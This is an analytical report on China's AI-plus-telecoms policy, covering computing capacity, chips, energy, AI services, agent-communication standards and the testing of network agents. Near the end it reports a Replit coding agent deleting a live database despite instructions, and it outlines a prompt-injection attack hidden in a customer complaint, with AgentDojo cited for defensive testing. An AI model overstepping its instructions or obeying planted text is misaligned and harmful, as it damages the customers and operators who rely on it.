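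Storage can be another limit. Ding Ran of the China Electronics Standardization Association says that AI chips often stand idle while they wait for data (李, 2026, in *863计划40年*). The ICT five-year plan aims to raise "advanced" storage from 540 to 1,700 exabytes by 2030 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Storage would roughly triple while computing power grew sixfold, leaving about half as much storage per EFLOPS. More storage alone wouldn't move data to the chips faster, and the plan has no headline indicator for that speed.

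### Idle chips during a shortage

Chinese companies report both a shortage of computing power and a lot of idle capacity. Tencent's investment grew by only 3% in 2025, less than it had planned, mainly because it couldn't buy enough AI chips. Yet Xia puts the average utilisation of China's AI computing centres below 60%. Fang says that most customers other than large-model developers rarely use more than 20% of the capacity they rent for a single purpose.

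Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that China lacks enough advanced chips, while older and weaker ones stand idle because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, says supply and demand are also mismatched in time and place. Demand peaks at certain hours, but prices don't fall at other times to attract flexible jobs, and places with cheap electricity have few customers.

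Zheng proposes three measures of use: the share of chips installed in racks, the share allocated to customers and the share doing productive work. If a centre has installed 90% of its chips and rented 80% of those to customers who use them half the time, only 36% of its chips are working on average. The centre could still advertise a utilisation rate of 80 or 90%.

Fang's 20% refers to customers' use of the capacity they have rented. Xia doesn't define the 60%, but if it is closer to the share of capacity rented out, much of the waste is capacity that customers rent and don't use. A national platform can't resell a card that a customer has paid for and left idle. Charging by use addresses this more directly, because the provider can give the card to someone else as soon as the customer stops using it.

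The best reported result comes from the national supercomputing internet, which connects more than 30 centres and 200,000 AI cards. CCTV reports that moving jobs between centres and queuing them raised utilisation from under 50% to full. No network of that size can be full all the time, since cards fail and jobs end early. A long queue also keeps machines busy but makes customers wait, so the improvement is hard to judge without waiting times. But scientific jobs can often wait until the next day, so they suit this kind of sharing.

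MIIT may soon have better data. It says the China Computing Power Platform will automatically monitor capacity nationwide by the end of 2026. But if the platform records only which machines are switched on, it will miss most of the waste Zheng describes.

### Chinese chips and American export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. It has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues still described China's chip supply as constrained by export restrictions. They also note that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips outside China from Western cloud companies, which a count of data centres in China would miss.

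Chinese suppliers have made clear progress. The cluster that opened in Zhengzhou in April 2026 runs 60,000 domestic cards. In July, Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, the first domestic cluster of 100,000 cards, at a trade fair, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). An exhibit is weaker evidence of progress than a cluster with paying customers, but several Chinese companies now sell large systems.

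These companies can't yet meet demand. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in June that no chip maker he dealt with had enough production capacity. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院) finds that China still depends on foreign companies to varying degrees for high-end training chips. It names limited access to advanced manufacturing and weak chip-design software as the main obstacles. Export controls therefore hold back China's own chip industry as well as its chip imports.

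Domestic chip suppliers have a better opportunity in running finished models than in training new ones. Training needs very fast calculation on many linked chips, while generating answers depends more on memory speed, so a slower processor with good memory can compete. Fang describes companies keeping the best foreign chips for training and running finished models on others. Tang hoped to do the same with more domestic chips in the second half of 2026.

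The ICT five-year plan calls for greater efforts to adapt computing facilities to domestic chips. This makes China less vulnerable to American policy but makes sharing computing power harder in the short run. When most customers used Nvidia, their software ran in most AI data centres. Each new Chinese chip adds another set of software to support, at least until the makers agree on common interfaces or a few win most of the market.

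### Electricity and efficiency

China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, less than 2% of the country's electricity. The National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 billion by 2030, or around 6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*.

Electricity use would therefore grow 4.7-fold while intelligent computing power grows 6.2-fold, so each kilowatt-hour would support about 31% more capacity than in 2025. That is a modest gain over five years for AI hardware. The comparison is rough, because the electricity figure includes ordinary data centres, but it suggests that officials don't expect efficiency to offset much of the growth. It could also mean they expect chips to be busier, since a working chip uses more power than an idle one.

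Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity delivered to its computing equipment. The ICT five-year plan sets a limit of 1.2, only slightly below the 2025 figure of 1.25 for new large facilities. Going from 1.25 to 1.2 would save 4% of the electricity for the same equipment. There isn't much left to gain, since a perfect data centre would have a PUE of 1. PUE also doesn't measure whether the equipment does any useful work. Zheng would prefer to count useful tokens per watt, which would rise with better chips and fuller use, although a centre could also raise it by switching to a smaller and less capable model.

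China is adding power stations quickly, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) presents electricity as its advantage over the United States. Everlyn and colleagues also describe Chinese builders as largely free of power constraints and able to finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months. But in northern Hebei, where data centres already use more than 10% of the electricity, Wang Zesen of the grid operator's research institute says that connecting a project to a substation of 220 kilovolts or above takes at least three to five years. Both accounts may be right, because a company can build quickly where a connection already exists. However, northern Hebei includes Zhangjiakou, which serves Beijing, so delays there affect one of the country's most useful locations for data centres.

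Data centres can help the grid by moving work to other hours. In August 2026, 11 centres in northern Hebei freed more than 100 megawatts within about 10 minutes during an evening peak. Training jobs can pause like this if they save their progress, but chatbots can't. At DataCanvas's price, an A100 chip earns 18 yuan an hour and uses less than 1 yuan of electricity, so cheaper power alone would almost never justify switching off a busy one. It is better to move jobs that can wait until chips would otherwise be idle.

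### Whether connection can make up for missing chips

Wang Peng, the Beijing researcher who expects networked clusters to offset local shortages, also argued to Global Times that the growth of large models has exposed how unevenly computing power is distributed, and that a connected network would allocate it more efficiently. He thinks China is moving from adding capacity to improving its quality and efficiency.

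Raising average utilisation from 60% to 80% would produce a third more work from the same chips, with very little extra construction. That is equivalent to nine or ten months of growth at the plan's rate. However, the calculation assumes that the idle chips can do the jobs that are waiting, and Pan Helin, the economist on MIIT's expert committee, sees this as the difficulty.

The bottlenecks Pan lists, according to China Policy, include poor coordination between different kinds of chip, a lack of scheduling protocols, and trade-offs between privacy and energy. The lack of scheduling protocols should be the easiest to fix. A manager at Lenovo told China Securities Journal in June that connecting computing centres would be easy once everyone followed the standards being drafted by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others. Such standards could plausibly make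 it easy to find, reserve and pay for machines, but a common reservation system would not make CUDA software run on an Ascend card.

Pan's point about privacy and energy presumably concerns sensitive data. A hospital in Shanghai could save money by sending scans to a data centre in western China, but it would have to trust the operator. It could avoid that by computing on encrypted data, though this often takes thousands of times as much computation, which would cancel any saving on electricity. Many hospitals will keep such work nearby no matter how good the national network becomes.

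Wang's argument is strongest for jobs that use common software, contain little sensitive data and can wait, such as weather forecasts or video rendering. It also works for popular models that providers have already adapted to several chips. It is weakest for training the largest models, where demand for advanced chips is highest and many weaker chips in different cities are a poor substitute. Fang accepts that Chinese chips limit the size of a single cluster, and he wants to link smaller sites to compensate. But he thinks customers should decide how to combine the sites, because they are paying. A model developer could then buy capacity from two companies and divide the work itself, using the national network only for the connection.

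## AI devices and services for households, industry and public services

Operators will recover the cost of faster networks and extra computing power only if customers buy products that use them. The third area of the guidelines covers these products in four tasks. MIIT's development department summarises the tasks, and 中国网 quotes them at greater length.

| Task | Products | Likely sellers | What the network adds |
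|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | AI phones, computers, wearables and home devices; robots with communication modules | Device makers, partly through operators' shops | Access to models too large for the device |
| Consumer services | Personal assistants, household management, home care, fitness, 3D films | Operators and internet companies | An existing line, home equipment and a monthly bill |
| Industry | A network combined with a model for one industry; smaller ready-made packages | Operators with equipment and software companies | Links between machines, and data that can stay on site |
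| Public welfare | Health monitoring, care of children and older people, classroom tools | Operators and specialist suppliers, often to public bodies | Dependable alerts and a link to carers, doctors or teachers |

Pan Helin, an economist on MIIT's expert committee, expects large-scale use to come first in highly automated "lights-out" factories, then in AI phones, computers and robots. He told 每日经济新闻 that operators could earn more by selling the network, model and computing power together, but said the business models were still unclear.

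### Phones, glasses and robots

MIIT's explanation doesn't define an AI phone, but *“揭榜挂帅”项目申报指南*, a call for projects from a national pilot base for AI on mobile devices, lists what such phones should do by the end of 2026. They should take in text, speech, images, video and sensor data, work out what a vague request means and carry out the steps across several apps. A developer has to show at least four such functions and supply 25 prototypes, which is a fairly easy test. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025) sets Shanghai a target of more than ten million each of AI computers, AI phones and new AI devices by 2027.

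Getting permission for an AI assistant to operate other companies' apps may be harder than building the phone it runs on. In December 2025 ByteDance and ZTE began selling a phone whose assistant could operate such apps by reading the screen and tapping. Some users soon had trouble logging in to WeChat, and within days ByteDance had switched off the assistant's WeChat functions and restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

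A faster network wouldn't have helped. Most requests to a phone assistant are too short to need one, but AI glasses might, because sending video to a model at 2 megabits per second for eight hours would upload 7.2 GB a day, roughly a third of what a typical Chinese mobile customer uses in a month.

MIIT wants companies to test communication modules, the small circuit boards that connect a machine to a mobile network, together with AI that controls robots. A walking robot has to keep its balance without outside help, so the network is more useful for sending it new instructions or letting a person take over when it gets stuck.

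### Inspecting wire at Xiangtan Steel

MIIT gives machine-vision inspection as one example of merging AI with telecoms. Xiangtan Steel, in Hunan province, uses it on a high-grade steel wire line, with a steel-industry model it developed with China Mobile and Huawei. The figures come from 财经网's *数智共昇 湘聚有为｜AI助力湖南千行百业发展新质生产力* (2026) and an article of the same title by 邓 (2026). Both articles came out of the same press tour in August 2026, so they aren't independent sources.

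The first job is tracking the wire, which moves along a conveyor on C-shaped hooks. Workers used to record the hook numbers by hand, and a mistake could mix up different materials. Cameras and a vision model now read each hook's number and position and check the hook for faults. According to 财经网, the model is right 99.99% of the time and prevents about 300,000 yuan of material losses a year.

The second job is finding defects. Eight high-definition cameras photograph the wire from all sides, and Huawei's Pangu model checks the images for flaws as thin as a hair. The company now inspects all of its wire this way, and inspection is more than 30% more efficient. Staff on the line can adjust the software with simple tools, so they don't have to wait for a programmer whenever the product changes.

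The 99.99% figure applies only to the hooks. Evaluating a defect detector requires both its miss rate and its false alarm rate, and the articles give neither. False alarms matter because flaws are rare. If one image in 1,000 showed a real flaw and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the others, staff would check about ten good pieces of wire for every bad one.

The reported latency is also incomplete, because 财经网 says defect recognition takes milliseconds but gives no separate figure for the network. Data volume is probably a bigger constraint than latency. A 5-megapixel camera taking 20 black-and-white pictures a second produces about 800 megabits per second before compression, so eight cameras would produce 6.4 gigabits per second, far more than an ordinary 5G cell can receive. Compressing each stream to 20 megabits per second would cut the total to 160 megabits per second, but could blur a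 hair-thin flaw. The sensible design is to connect the cameras by cable to a nearby server and use the wider network to carry results and sample images for retraining. 5G has a clearer advantage for moving equipment, such as the remotely operated cranes that China Mobile and Huawei had already connected at Xiangtan.

China Telecom demonstrated a different approach to the bandwidth problem at a Shanghai conference in July. Its system turns video into tokens and reconstructs the picture at the other end, using 3% of the original bandwidth. 新华网 reports almost no visible difference in quality. That would be good enough for watching a site remotely, but an inspector would need to know that the software hadn't removed or added a crack.

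Xiangtan has spent 1 billion yuan over five years on its smart factory, including more than 100 robots, three unmanned production lines and 55 uses of AI. The company reports a direct benefit of more than 50 million yuan a year, a rate that would recover the investment in up to 20 years. 邓 instead describes the 50 million as *new* benefit each year. If the annual benefit grew by 50 million every year, the company would recover the investment in about six years.

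The cost of the inspection system alone isn't public, so its payback can't be calculated. The savings from reading hooks come to only 0.6% of the 50 million. Finding defects could be worth much more, since Xiangtan supplies steel for bridges and offshore structures, where a bad batch can be very expensive.

### Packages for smaller firms

Few companies can spend a billion yuan on a smart factory. By July 2026, more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers (those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan) used AI, according to 新华网. In September a vice-minister put the number of "5G factories" at 1,260, 新华网 reports. An MIIT plan explained in 工业和信息化部's *深化AI与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化* (2026) calls for at least 50,000 companies, only about a tenth of China's larger industrial companies, to upgrade their industrial networks by 2028.

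For small firms, the guidelines propose modular "network + AI" packages. A workshop might rent a connection, two cameras and a ready-made inspection model for a monthly fee, then add a stock-control module later. The workshop avoids a large initial payment, and the operator can sell the same modules to many firms.

Small firms often make short runs of unusual parts, so a model trained on one company's valves may not detect flaws in another's hinges. Paying someone to collect and label new pictures could make a cheap package expensive.

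MIIT's proposal for "smart clusters" could help here, because many Chinese towns specialise in one product. For example, if 50 neighbouring valve makers shared a model that cost 500,000 yuan to adapt, each would pay 10,000 yuan. But they would have to share pictures of their defective valves, which competitors may be reluctant to do.

Zhang Li, who heads a research institute under MIIT, recommends vouchers to make computing power and models cheaper for small firms. At an internet conference in July, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, called for bringing AI and computing power to small firms and making it cheaper for traditional industries to adopt them. Both evidently think that many small firms still find AI too expensive. MIIT has not published how many small firms buy the operators' packages.

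### What operators earn

China Mobile's results for the first half of 2026 show that its AI business is still small. The figures in the table come from 证券时报's *中国移动上半年实现净利润789亿元 AI正成为移动流量增长新来源*.

| China Mobile, January–June 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Communications services | 350.4 | −5.7% |
| Computing services | 52.9 | +14% |
| AI computing (part of computing services) | 5.3 | +130.1% |
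| "Intelligent services" | 49.3 | +0.9% |

AI computing brought in about 1.2% of the company's main business revenue. It grew by 3 billion yuan, while communications revenue fell by about 21 billion, partly because value-added tax on mobile data, text messages and broadband rose from 6% to 9%. If prices had stayed the same, the tax would have cut revenue from these services by about 2.8%, or roughly half the drop. AI computing is growing fast but is still far too small to make up for the rest of the drop.

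The "intelligent services" line is larger, but much of it may have little to do with AI. It includes digital culture, which grew by 12.5%, and data and algorithms, which grew by 6.9%, according to 张's *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%*. Since the whole line grew by only 0.9%, other parts must have stagnated or shrunk. The 486% growth in AI data centre revenue given in the article's title is hard to interpret without the amount in yuan.

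Households use AI, but mostly from companies other than their telecom operator. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, and internet companies make the most popular apps. China Mobile's best consumer figure is 360 million uses of AI features for watching the World Cup on its video service. That figure can include many uses by the same person, and it doesn't show that anyone paid extra. The company was still testing its token price plans in several provinces in August.

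Operators have some advantages in the home. China Mobile has 337 million broadband customers, whom it already bills every month, and it can send someone to install a camera or repair a gateway. An assistant that manages the heating, door lock and television might be easier to sell with installation and on the existing bill than as another app. But customers can use a rival's assistant over the same broadband line, so the operator has to offer a better service or a lower price.

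The State Council's AI Plus opinions set a much broader goal, with adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. If phones with unused assistants count as adoption, much of this goal could be met by adding assistants through software updates.

### Care, classrooms and privacy

In *can tech reshape health and ageing*, China Policy writes that officials want to spread technology through society to expand services and boost consumption. Care of older people serves both aims. A sensor in the home can detect a fall, and a wristband can report an irregular pulse. These alerts contain very little data, so a reliable connection matters more than a fast one.

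Staff also have to answer the alarms. If a service monitors 10,000 people over 65 and each sensor gives one false alarm a month, staff would receive about 330 false alarms a day. The World Health Organization estimates that 28 to 35% of people over 65 fall each year, which would mean eight or nine real falls a day in this group, or about 40 false alarms for every fall. Operators that sell such a service cheaply will need either much better sensors or a large call centre.

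MIIT's explanation doesn't discuss privacy in these services, so they come under general law. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classes health data, biometric data and all personal data of children under 14 as sensitive. Companies must have a specific purpose and a real need for such data, and must assess the risks before handling it. If they rely on consent, they need separate consent for this data, given by a parent or guardian for children under 14. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. Since 2024, companies have had to audit their handling of minors' data every year.

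The law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family matters. A daughter who checks on her father through a camera is exempt, but the operator that stores and analyses the video is not. If the father can make his own decisions, the operator needs his consent, even if the daughter ordered and pays for the service. In practice, the person who sets up the app usually taps "agree", and the operator may never speak to the father.

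Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 require companies to keep face data on the recognition device unless the person separately agrees to its transfer or another law allows it. The rules favour cameras that analyse video in the home and send out only an alert. A fall detector doesn't need to recognise faces, and a radar sensor can detect falls without taking pictures. Such designs also limit the damage from hacking. Chinese police have broken up groups that sold access to other people's home cameras.

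Consent works less well in schools, because parents may feel unable to refuse. After a controversy over facial recognition in classrooms in 2019, an education ministry official said the ministry would restrict its use. AI monitoring of the university entrance exam is easier to defend, because it has a narrow purpose and lasts a few days. China Mobile's computing centre in Hunan supports this monitoring across the province. Software that scored pupils' attention in every lesson would collect far more data for a much less certain benefit.

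### Which uses count towards the 30

The 2028 target of more than 30 "high-value" uses probably refers to jobs inside operators' own networks rather than to services like these. In the Chinese text, the phrase comes straight after the goal for network autonomy, and operators use almost the same phrase for such jobs. In August 2026, China Mobile reported that 21 "high-value scenarios" in its autonomous networks had reached L4, according to 证券时报. Xinhua's English term, "use cases", is broader and could also describe wire inspection or a fall alarm.

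If MIIT is counting those, China Mobile alone needs only nine or ten more to reach 30 by 2028, and all of them could be invisible to customers, such as saving energy at night. If MIIT is counting services for customers, 30 is low. Xiangtan Steel reports 55 uses of AI, and MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) calls for 500 typical uses in manufacturing by 2027.

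MIIT published no criteria or list with the guidelines. On 26 August, vice-minister Xin Guobin said the ministry would go industry by industry to identify high-value uses of AI, 东方财富网 reports. He was speaking about industrial policy in general, so the result may be a separate list.

A useful test would measure the gain against what the customer did before, include the full cost, and require several customers who pay without a subsidy. It should also check whether the operator's network made any difference. Xiangtan's hook reader has a measured saving but no published cost, and its defect detector has no published error rate. Neither would pass on that evidence, although the steelworks probably has the missing figures.

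## Agent protocols, security testing and state supervision

A household assistant that books a hospital appointment has to communicate with the hospital's software, and a factory's agent that needs a faster line has to communicate with the telecom operator's. These agents will often come from different makers. If 20 makers each built a separate connection to every other maker's agents, they would have to maintain 190 connections in total. With a common protocol (a set of rules for the form and order of messages), each maker would have to support only that protocol.

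Before two agents can work together, one has to find the other, check who runs it and learn where to send messages. People do this for websites with search engines, company names and web addresses, but there may be far more agents than websites. Wang Xiaoyun, China Mobile's chief engineer, thinks networks may have to connect hundreds of billions or even trillions of agents, models, datasets and other items, according to 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). The ICT five-year plan's forecast of 6.5 billion connections by 2030 covers only devices.

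### One request, step by step

China published its first national standards for connecting agents in June 2026, a series of seven documents numbered GB/Z 185-2026. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how the parts fit together, and the invented example below goes through them in order.

A factory in Suzhou has to send 20 terabytes of images to a data centre in Guizhou by 6 a.m. Its line carries 1 Gbps, so the transfer would take 44 hours. The factory's agent, bought from a software company, has to request more capacity from the telecom operator's agent.

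1. **Registration.** Some time earlier, both owners registered their agents. A registration service checked each agent, opened an account for it and issued an identity code and a digital credential.
2. **Description.** The operator published a description of its agent, which can raise the capacity of leased lines in Jiangsu to 10 Gbps.
3. **Discovery.** The factory's agent asks a discovery service who can change its line, and receives the code and address of the operator's agent.
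4. **Authentication.** The two agents exchange credentials. Each checks that a recognised service issued the other's credential and hasn't withdrawn it.
5. **Authorisation.** The operator's agent checks that the factory's agent may place orders for this customer.
6. **Interaction.** The factory's agent requests 10 Gbps from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and the operator's agent quotes a price.
7. **Tool use.** The operator's agent sends a command to the software that controls the line and confirms the new speed.

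At 10 Gbps the images arrive in under five hours.

Authorisation is probably the hardest step to get right. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the state planning commission and MIIT issued separate opinions on AI agents (World Internet Conference, 2026). According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, these opinions distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission and decisions that an agent may make alone. The factory manager might let the factory's agent spend up to 500 yuan a night without asking. The operator's agent would then need proof of both that limit and the factory's identity.

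Authentication shows that a message came from a registered agent, but the agent may have misinterpreted its owner's instructions. A thief with a stolen credential would also pass the check until the registration service revoked the credential.

### China's plans for an internet of agents

The guidelines list an "internet of agents" (智能体互联网) among the core technologies for China to develop, 证券时报 (Securities Times) reports. The task on network agents also calls for 自主智能体通信协议, which probably means "home-grown agent communication protocols". It could also mean protocols for autonomous agents, but in Chinese industrial policy 自主 usually refers to technology that China controls itself.

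The ICT five-year plan goes much further, calling for an identity system for agents and an upgrade of the domain name system (DNS), which turns web names into network addresses. It also lists registration, authentication, address look-up and a way to establish who owns an agent. Gateways would connect separate networks of agents, and international nodes would serve agents abroad and link the Chinese system to the main foreign ones. The plan also calls for monitoring, warning and security control throughout an agent's life.

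Other documents are more cautious. 钛媒体 reports that in July 2026 MIIT and three other bodies proposed to "explore" an agent network with common protocols. The November network plan proposes only to study and plan a "smart internet". According to 第一财经, Han Xia, a senior member of MIIT's communications technology committee, said in July that the architecture was still unclear and that China had not yet unified its identifiers and protocols.

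Since then the number of Chinese systems has grown. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) and China Telecom had already presented domain names and gateways for agents in April, according to GMT8 Press' *Intelligent entity internet domain system and AI intelligent entity gateway system released* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the MIIT research institute, started a "trusted handshake" protocol in May and opened its own identity network in October. In July, the first identity codes under GB/Z 185, more than 2,000 in total, were issued at a standards meeting in Beijing, 每日经济新闻 reports. A registration and look-up platform followed at the World Internet Conference in November.

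CNNIC built a second system with Alibaba Cloud and others. According to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), agents use DNS to find one another, check each other's certificates and then open an encrypted channel. The platform records registrations in a log that nobody can alter undetected. Its backers promise that an agent registered once will be discoverable worldwide, but other countries' systems would first have to recognise the registration. Some of the Chinese systems may share parts or merge later. Until they do, a company may have to register the same agent several times, which is the sort of duplication the national standards are supposed to end.

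### MCP, A2A and the international standards bodies

Developers already use two American protocols for much of this. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI systems to tools and data. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give another a task and follow its progress. Both have since moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software. In the Suzhou example, the factory's agent could place its order through A2A, and the operator's agent could use the line-control software through MCP.

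| | MCP | A2A | GB/Z 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Agent to tool | Agent to agent | Both |
| Finding the other side | A developer enters an address or uses a catalogue | An "agent card" at a known web address | A discovery service |
| Proving identity | Ordinary web certificates and log-ins | The same, with optional signatures on the cards | A code and credential from a registration service |
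| Central registration | Optional | Optional | Part of the design |

MIIT argues that the foreign protocols have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs. A draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) partly supports this. In it, Sarker (2026) finds that neither MCP nor A2A defines how to discover agents across organisations' systems or how to prove a chain of delegation. Such a chain would show, for example, that the factory manager authorised one agent, which then authorised another. But developers could add these functions to both protocols, and Chinese companies have reason to prefer that. An Alibaba employee told an IETF meeting in July 2026 that the company was deploying MCP.

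The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has started with a narrow part of the problem. Under the charter in IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), a new working group will develop ways to find agents in one place (such as a shop), inside an organisation or among partners that already trust each other. The group will consider building on DNS, and each organisation could publish its own list of agents. The charter excludes searching the wider internet and managing agents' identities, at least for now.

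A second proposed group would work on tracking long exchanges among several agents. Speakers from Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile, Alibaba and Cisco presented the idea in Vienna in July. One of their examples was a business trip on which the traveller cancels the hotel but keeps the flight, so several companies' agents have to stop some work and continue the rest. According to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), 154 people wanted a working group and 51 didn't in a non-binding show of hands, but only 38 thought the proposed scope was right and 124 thought it was wrong. One participant asked why developers who already use MCP and A2A would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer.

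Chinese engineers have also sent the IETF more centralised designs. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei draft that expired in May 2026, proposed that gateways manage agents' identities, including registration and identifiers. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also proposed a gateway design. Anyone can submit such a draft and most never become standards, so the number of Chinese drafts is a poor measure of Chinese influence.

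3GPP now includes AI agents in its study of what 6G should do. In the China Mobile presentation *AI智能体与6G通信*, 徐 quotes the study's definition of an agent as an intelligent entity that can interact with its surroundings, reason, learn, decide and carry out tasks, alone or with others. This work is early, since 3GPP plans its first 6G specifications for a later release. 徐 wants 3GPP, the IETF, the web standards body W3C and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to agree on a common framework. W3C has a community group working on agent discovery, identity and descriptions of agents' abilities, so several bodies are already working on the same problems.

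In 2023 the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecoms, named "AI and communication" as one of six uses for 6G. It planned to set performance requirements for 6G radio in 2026. The ITU also works on security and identity, and Arnaud Taddei, who chairs its security study group, urged the Vienna meeting to use that work rather than redefine identity again. Governments have more say at the ITU than at the IETF, which can make it attractive for Chinese proposals. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed a new internet protocol, "New IP", at the ITU. The IETF and several Western governments opposed it, partly because they saw no need to replace the existing protocols.

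### Traceable agents, surveillance and split standards

If an agent orders a thousand lines by mistake, the operator needs to know who will pay for them. Naveed Ihsanullah argued in Vienna that audit records are worth keeping only if someone can tell who was responsible for the agent. Ordinary credentials expire and don't identify a lasting owner. The ICT five-year plan at least addresses this gap by treating ownership as a basic function of the agent network.

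Knowing who owns an agent won't settle every dispute. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told the November forum that agents keep learning and can call on other agents, which makes them harder to supervise than apps and complicates liability. For example, the factory's agent might have used a third company's agent to plan the transfer, and that agent might have requested the wrong line.

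The records that settle such disputes would also be useful for surveillance. A company that runs a look-up service could learn that someone's assistant had contacted a cancer clinic and then an employment lawyer, without reading either message. In the GB/Z 185 architecture, one group of services handles both discovery and message routing, so a single provider could see who looked for whom and how often they then communicated.

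Chinese critics have raised a similar objection to identity checks on people. When the government proposed a national internet ID in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared it to installing a monitor on everyone's online behaviour. The ID took effect in July 2025 as a voluntary service. An agent's code identifies software, but if the registry links that code to a person, the code could reveal at least as much about that person as an internet ID.

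Designers can reduce this risk by letting agents check a credential's signature themselves, without telling the registry about each check. A participant in Vienna suggested passing on proof that a request is legitimate without revealing who made it. Such designs protect people from the companies that handle their requests, but if the registry keeps the link between code and owner, the state can still ask for it.

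Another concern is that a registration service with the power to suspend a fraudster's agent could also suspend a journalist's. If other agents refuse to deal with unregistered ones, the journalist would lose access to many services at once. The five-year plan doesn't mention a way to appeal. Private companies could also gain some of this power by running web domains for agents, though they couldn't stop an agent from using a different domain. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌、Meta 等公司竞逐申请 .agent 域名* that Meta and OpenAI are among ten applicants to run the .agent domain.

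Foreign companies may also face two sets of rules. GB/Z documents are voluntary guidance, but SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that China's standards administration plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot tests. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, warns that all agents operating in China may then need a Chinese code.

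This would not necessarily split the internet of agents in two, because a foreign agent could hold a Chinese code and still use A2A. A separate message format would cost more, since companies would have to maintain two versions of their software or rely on a gateway to translate. In a similar case, China ordered in 2003 that wireless equipment sold in the country use a Chinese security standard, WAPI, but suspended the rule in 2004 after American objections.

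### Testing an agent that can change a live network

An operator's network agent can do more damage than a badly designed booking assistant. The guidelines call for evaluating the functions, performance and risks of network agents and AI equipment. The passage 中国网 quotes gives the purpose as helping such equipment reach the market, and sets no standard for passing.

A functional test of an agent that changes leased lines would check whether it changes the right line. A performance test would measure how quickly the agent handles 500 simultaneous orders. A risk test would give the agent false readings or contradictory orders, or cut its connection halfway through a change.

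Broken connections deserve particular attention because an agent can cut itself off from the network. In October 2021, Facebook engineers issued a command to check the capacity of the company's backbone network, but it disconnected the backbone. A bug prevented an audit tool from stopping the command. The engineers lost remote access, so some had to go to the data centres to restore service.

Automated systems can also undo each other's work. In October 2025, one part of Amazon's address-management software applied an old plan, and another part then deleted that plan as out of date. This left a major database service in Amazon's busiest region without an address, and many websites and apps failed. Amazon's account describes ordinary automation, but AI agents that share control of a network could interfere with each other in the same way.

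A language model adds the risk that it ignores an instruction or follows the wrong one. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to make no changes. A network agent also reads text that outsiders can write, such as customer complaints. An attacker could submit a complaint about slow broadband that contains a hidden instruction to switch off a security filter.

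Researchers have published ways to test for some of these failures. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks and 629 security tests in which the material an agent reads can contain hostile instructions. The tasks cover office work, banking and travel, but a tester could put similar instructions in alarm logs. For configuration errors, Ye and colleagues (2020) described Hoyan, a program Alibaba uses to predict how a change will affect its worldwide network before anyone makes the change. Hoyan had been in use for more than two years when they described it, so Chinese regulators would have an existing method to build on.

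Testers need a lot of trials to show that serious errors are rare. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 changes therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. That is practical in a simulator but not on a live network, and the simulator has to resemble the real network for the result to apply there. The operator also has to repeat the tests after each major update, since the new version may behave differently.

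Limits on what an agent may change are at least as important as its error rate. An agent that makes 10,000 changes a day and gets 99.9% of them right makes ten mistakes a day. If each mistake can affect only one base station with 500 users, about 5,000 people have poor service for an hour. One mistake in the core network could affect millions. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Network Management Agent (NMA) into ACTN-Based Optical Network*, propose adding an agent to an existing control system for optical networks. An arrangement like this allows the older software to reject any command outside fixed limits, even if the agent gives that command a high confidence score.

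### AI against hackers and fraudsters

The guidelines also call for using AI to detect advanced network attacks and abnormal data flows. Such software learns what is normal for each machine. If a server that usually sends data only to a backup site starts sending gigabytes to an unknown address at night, the software raises an alarm or cuts the connection.

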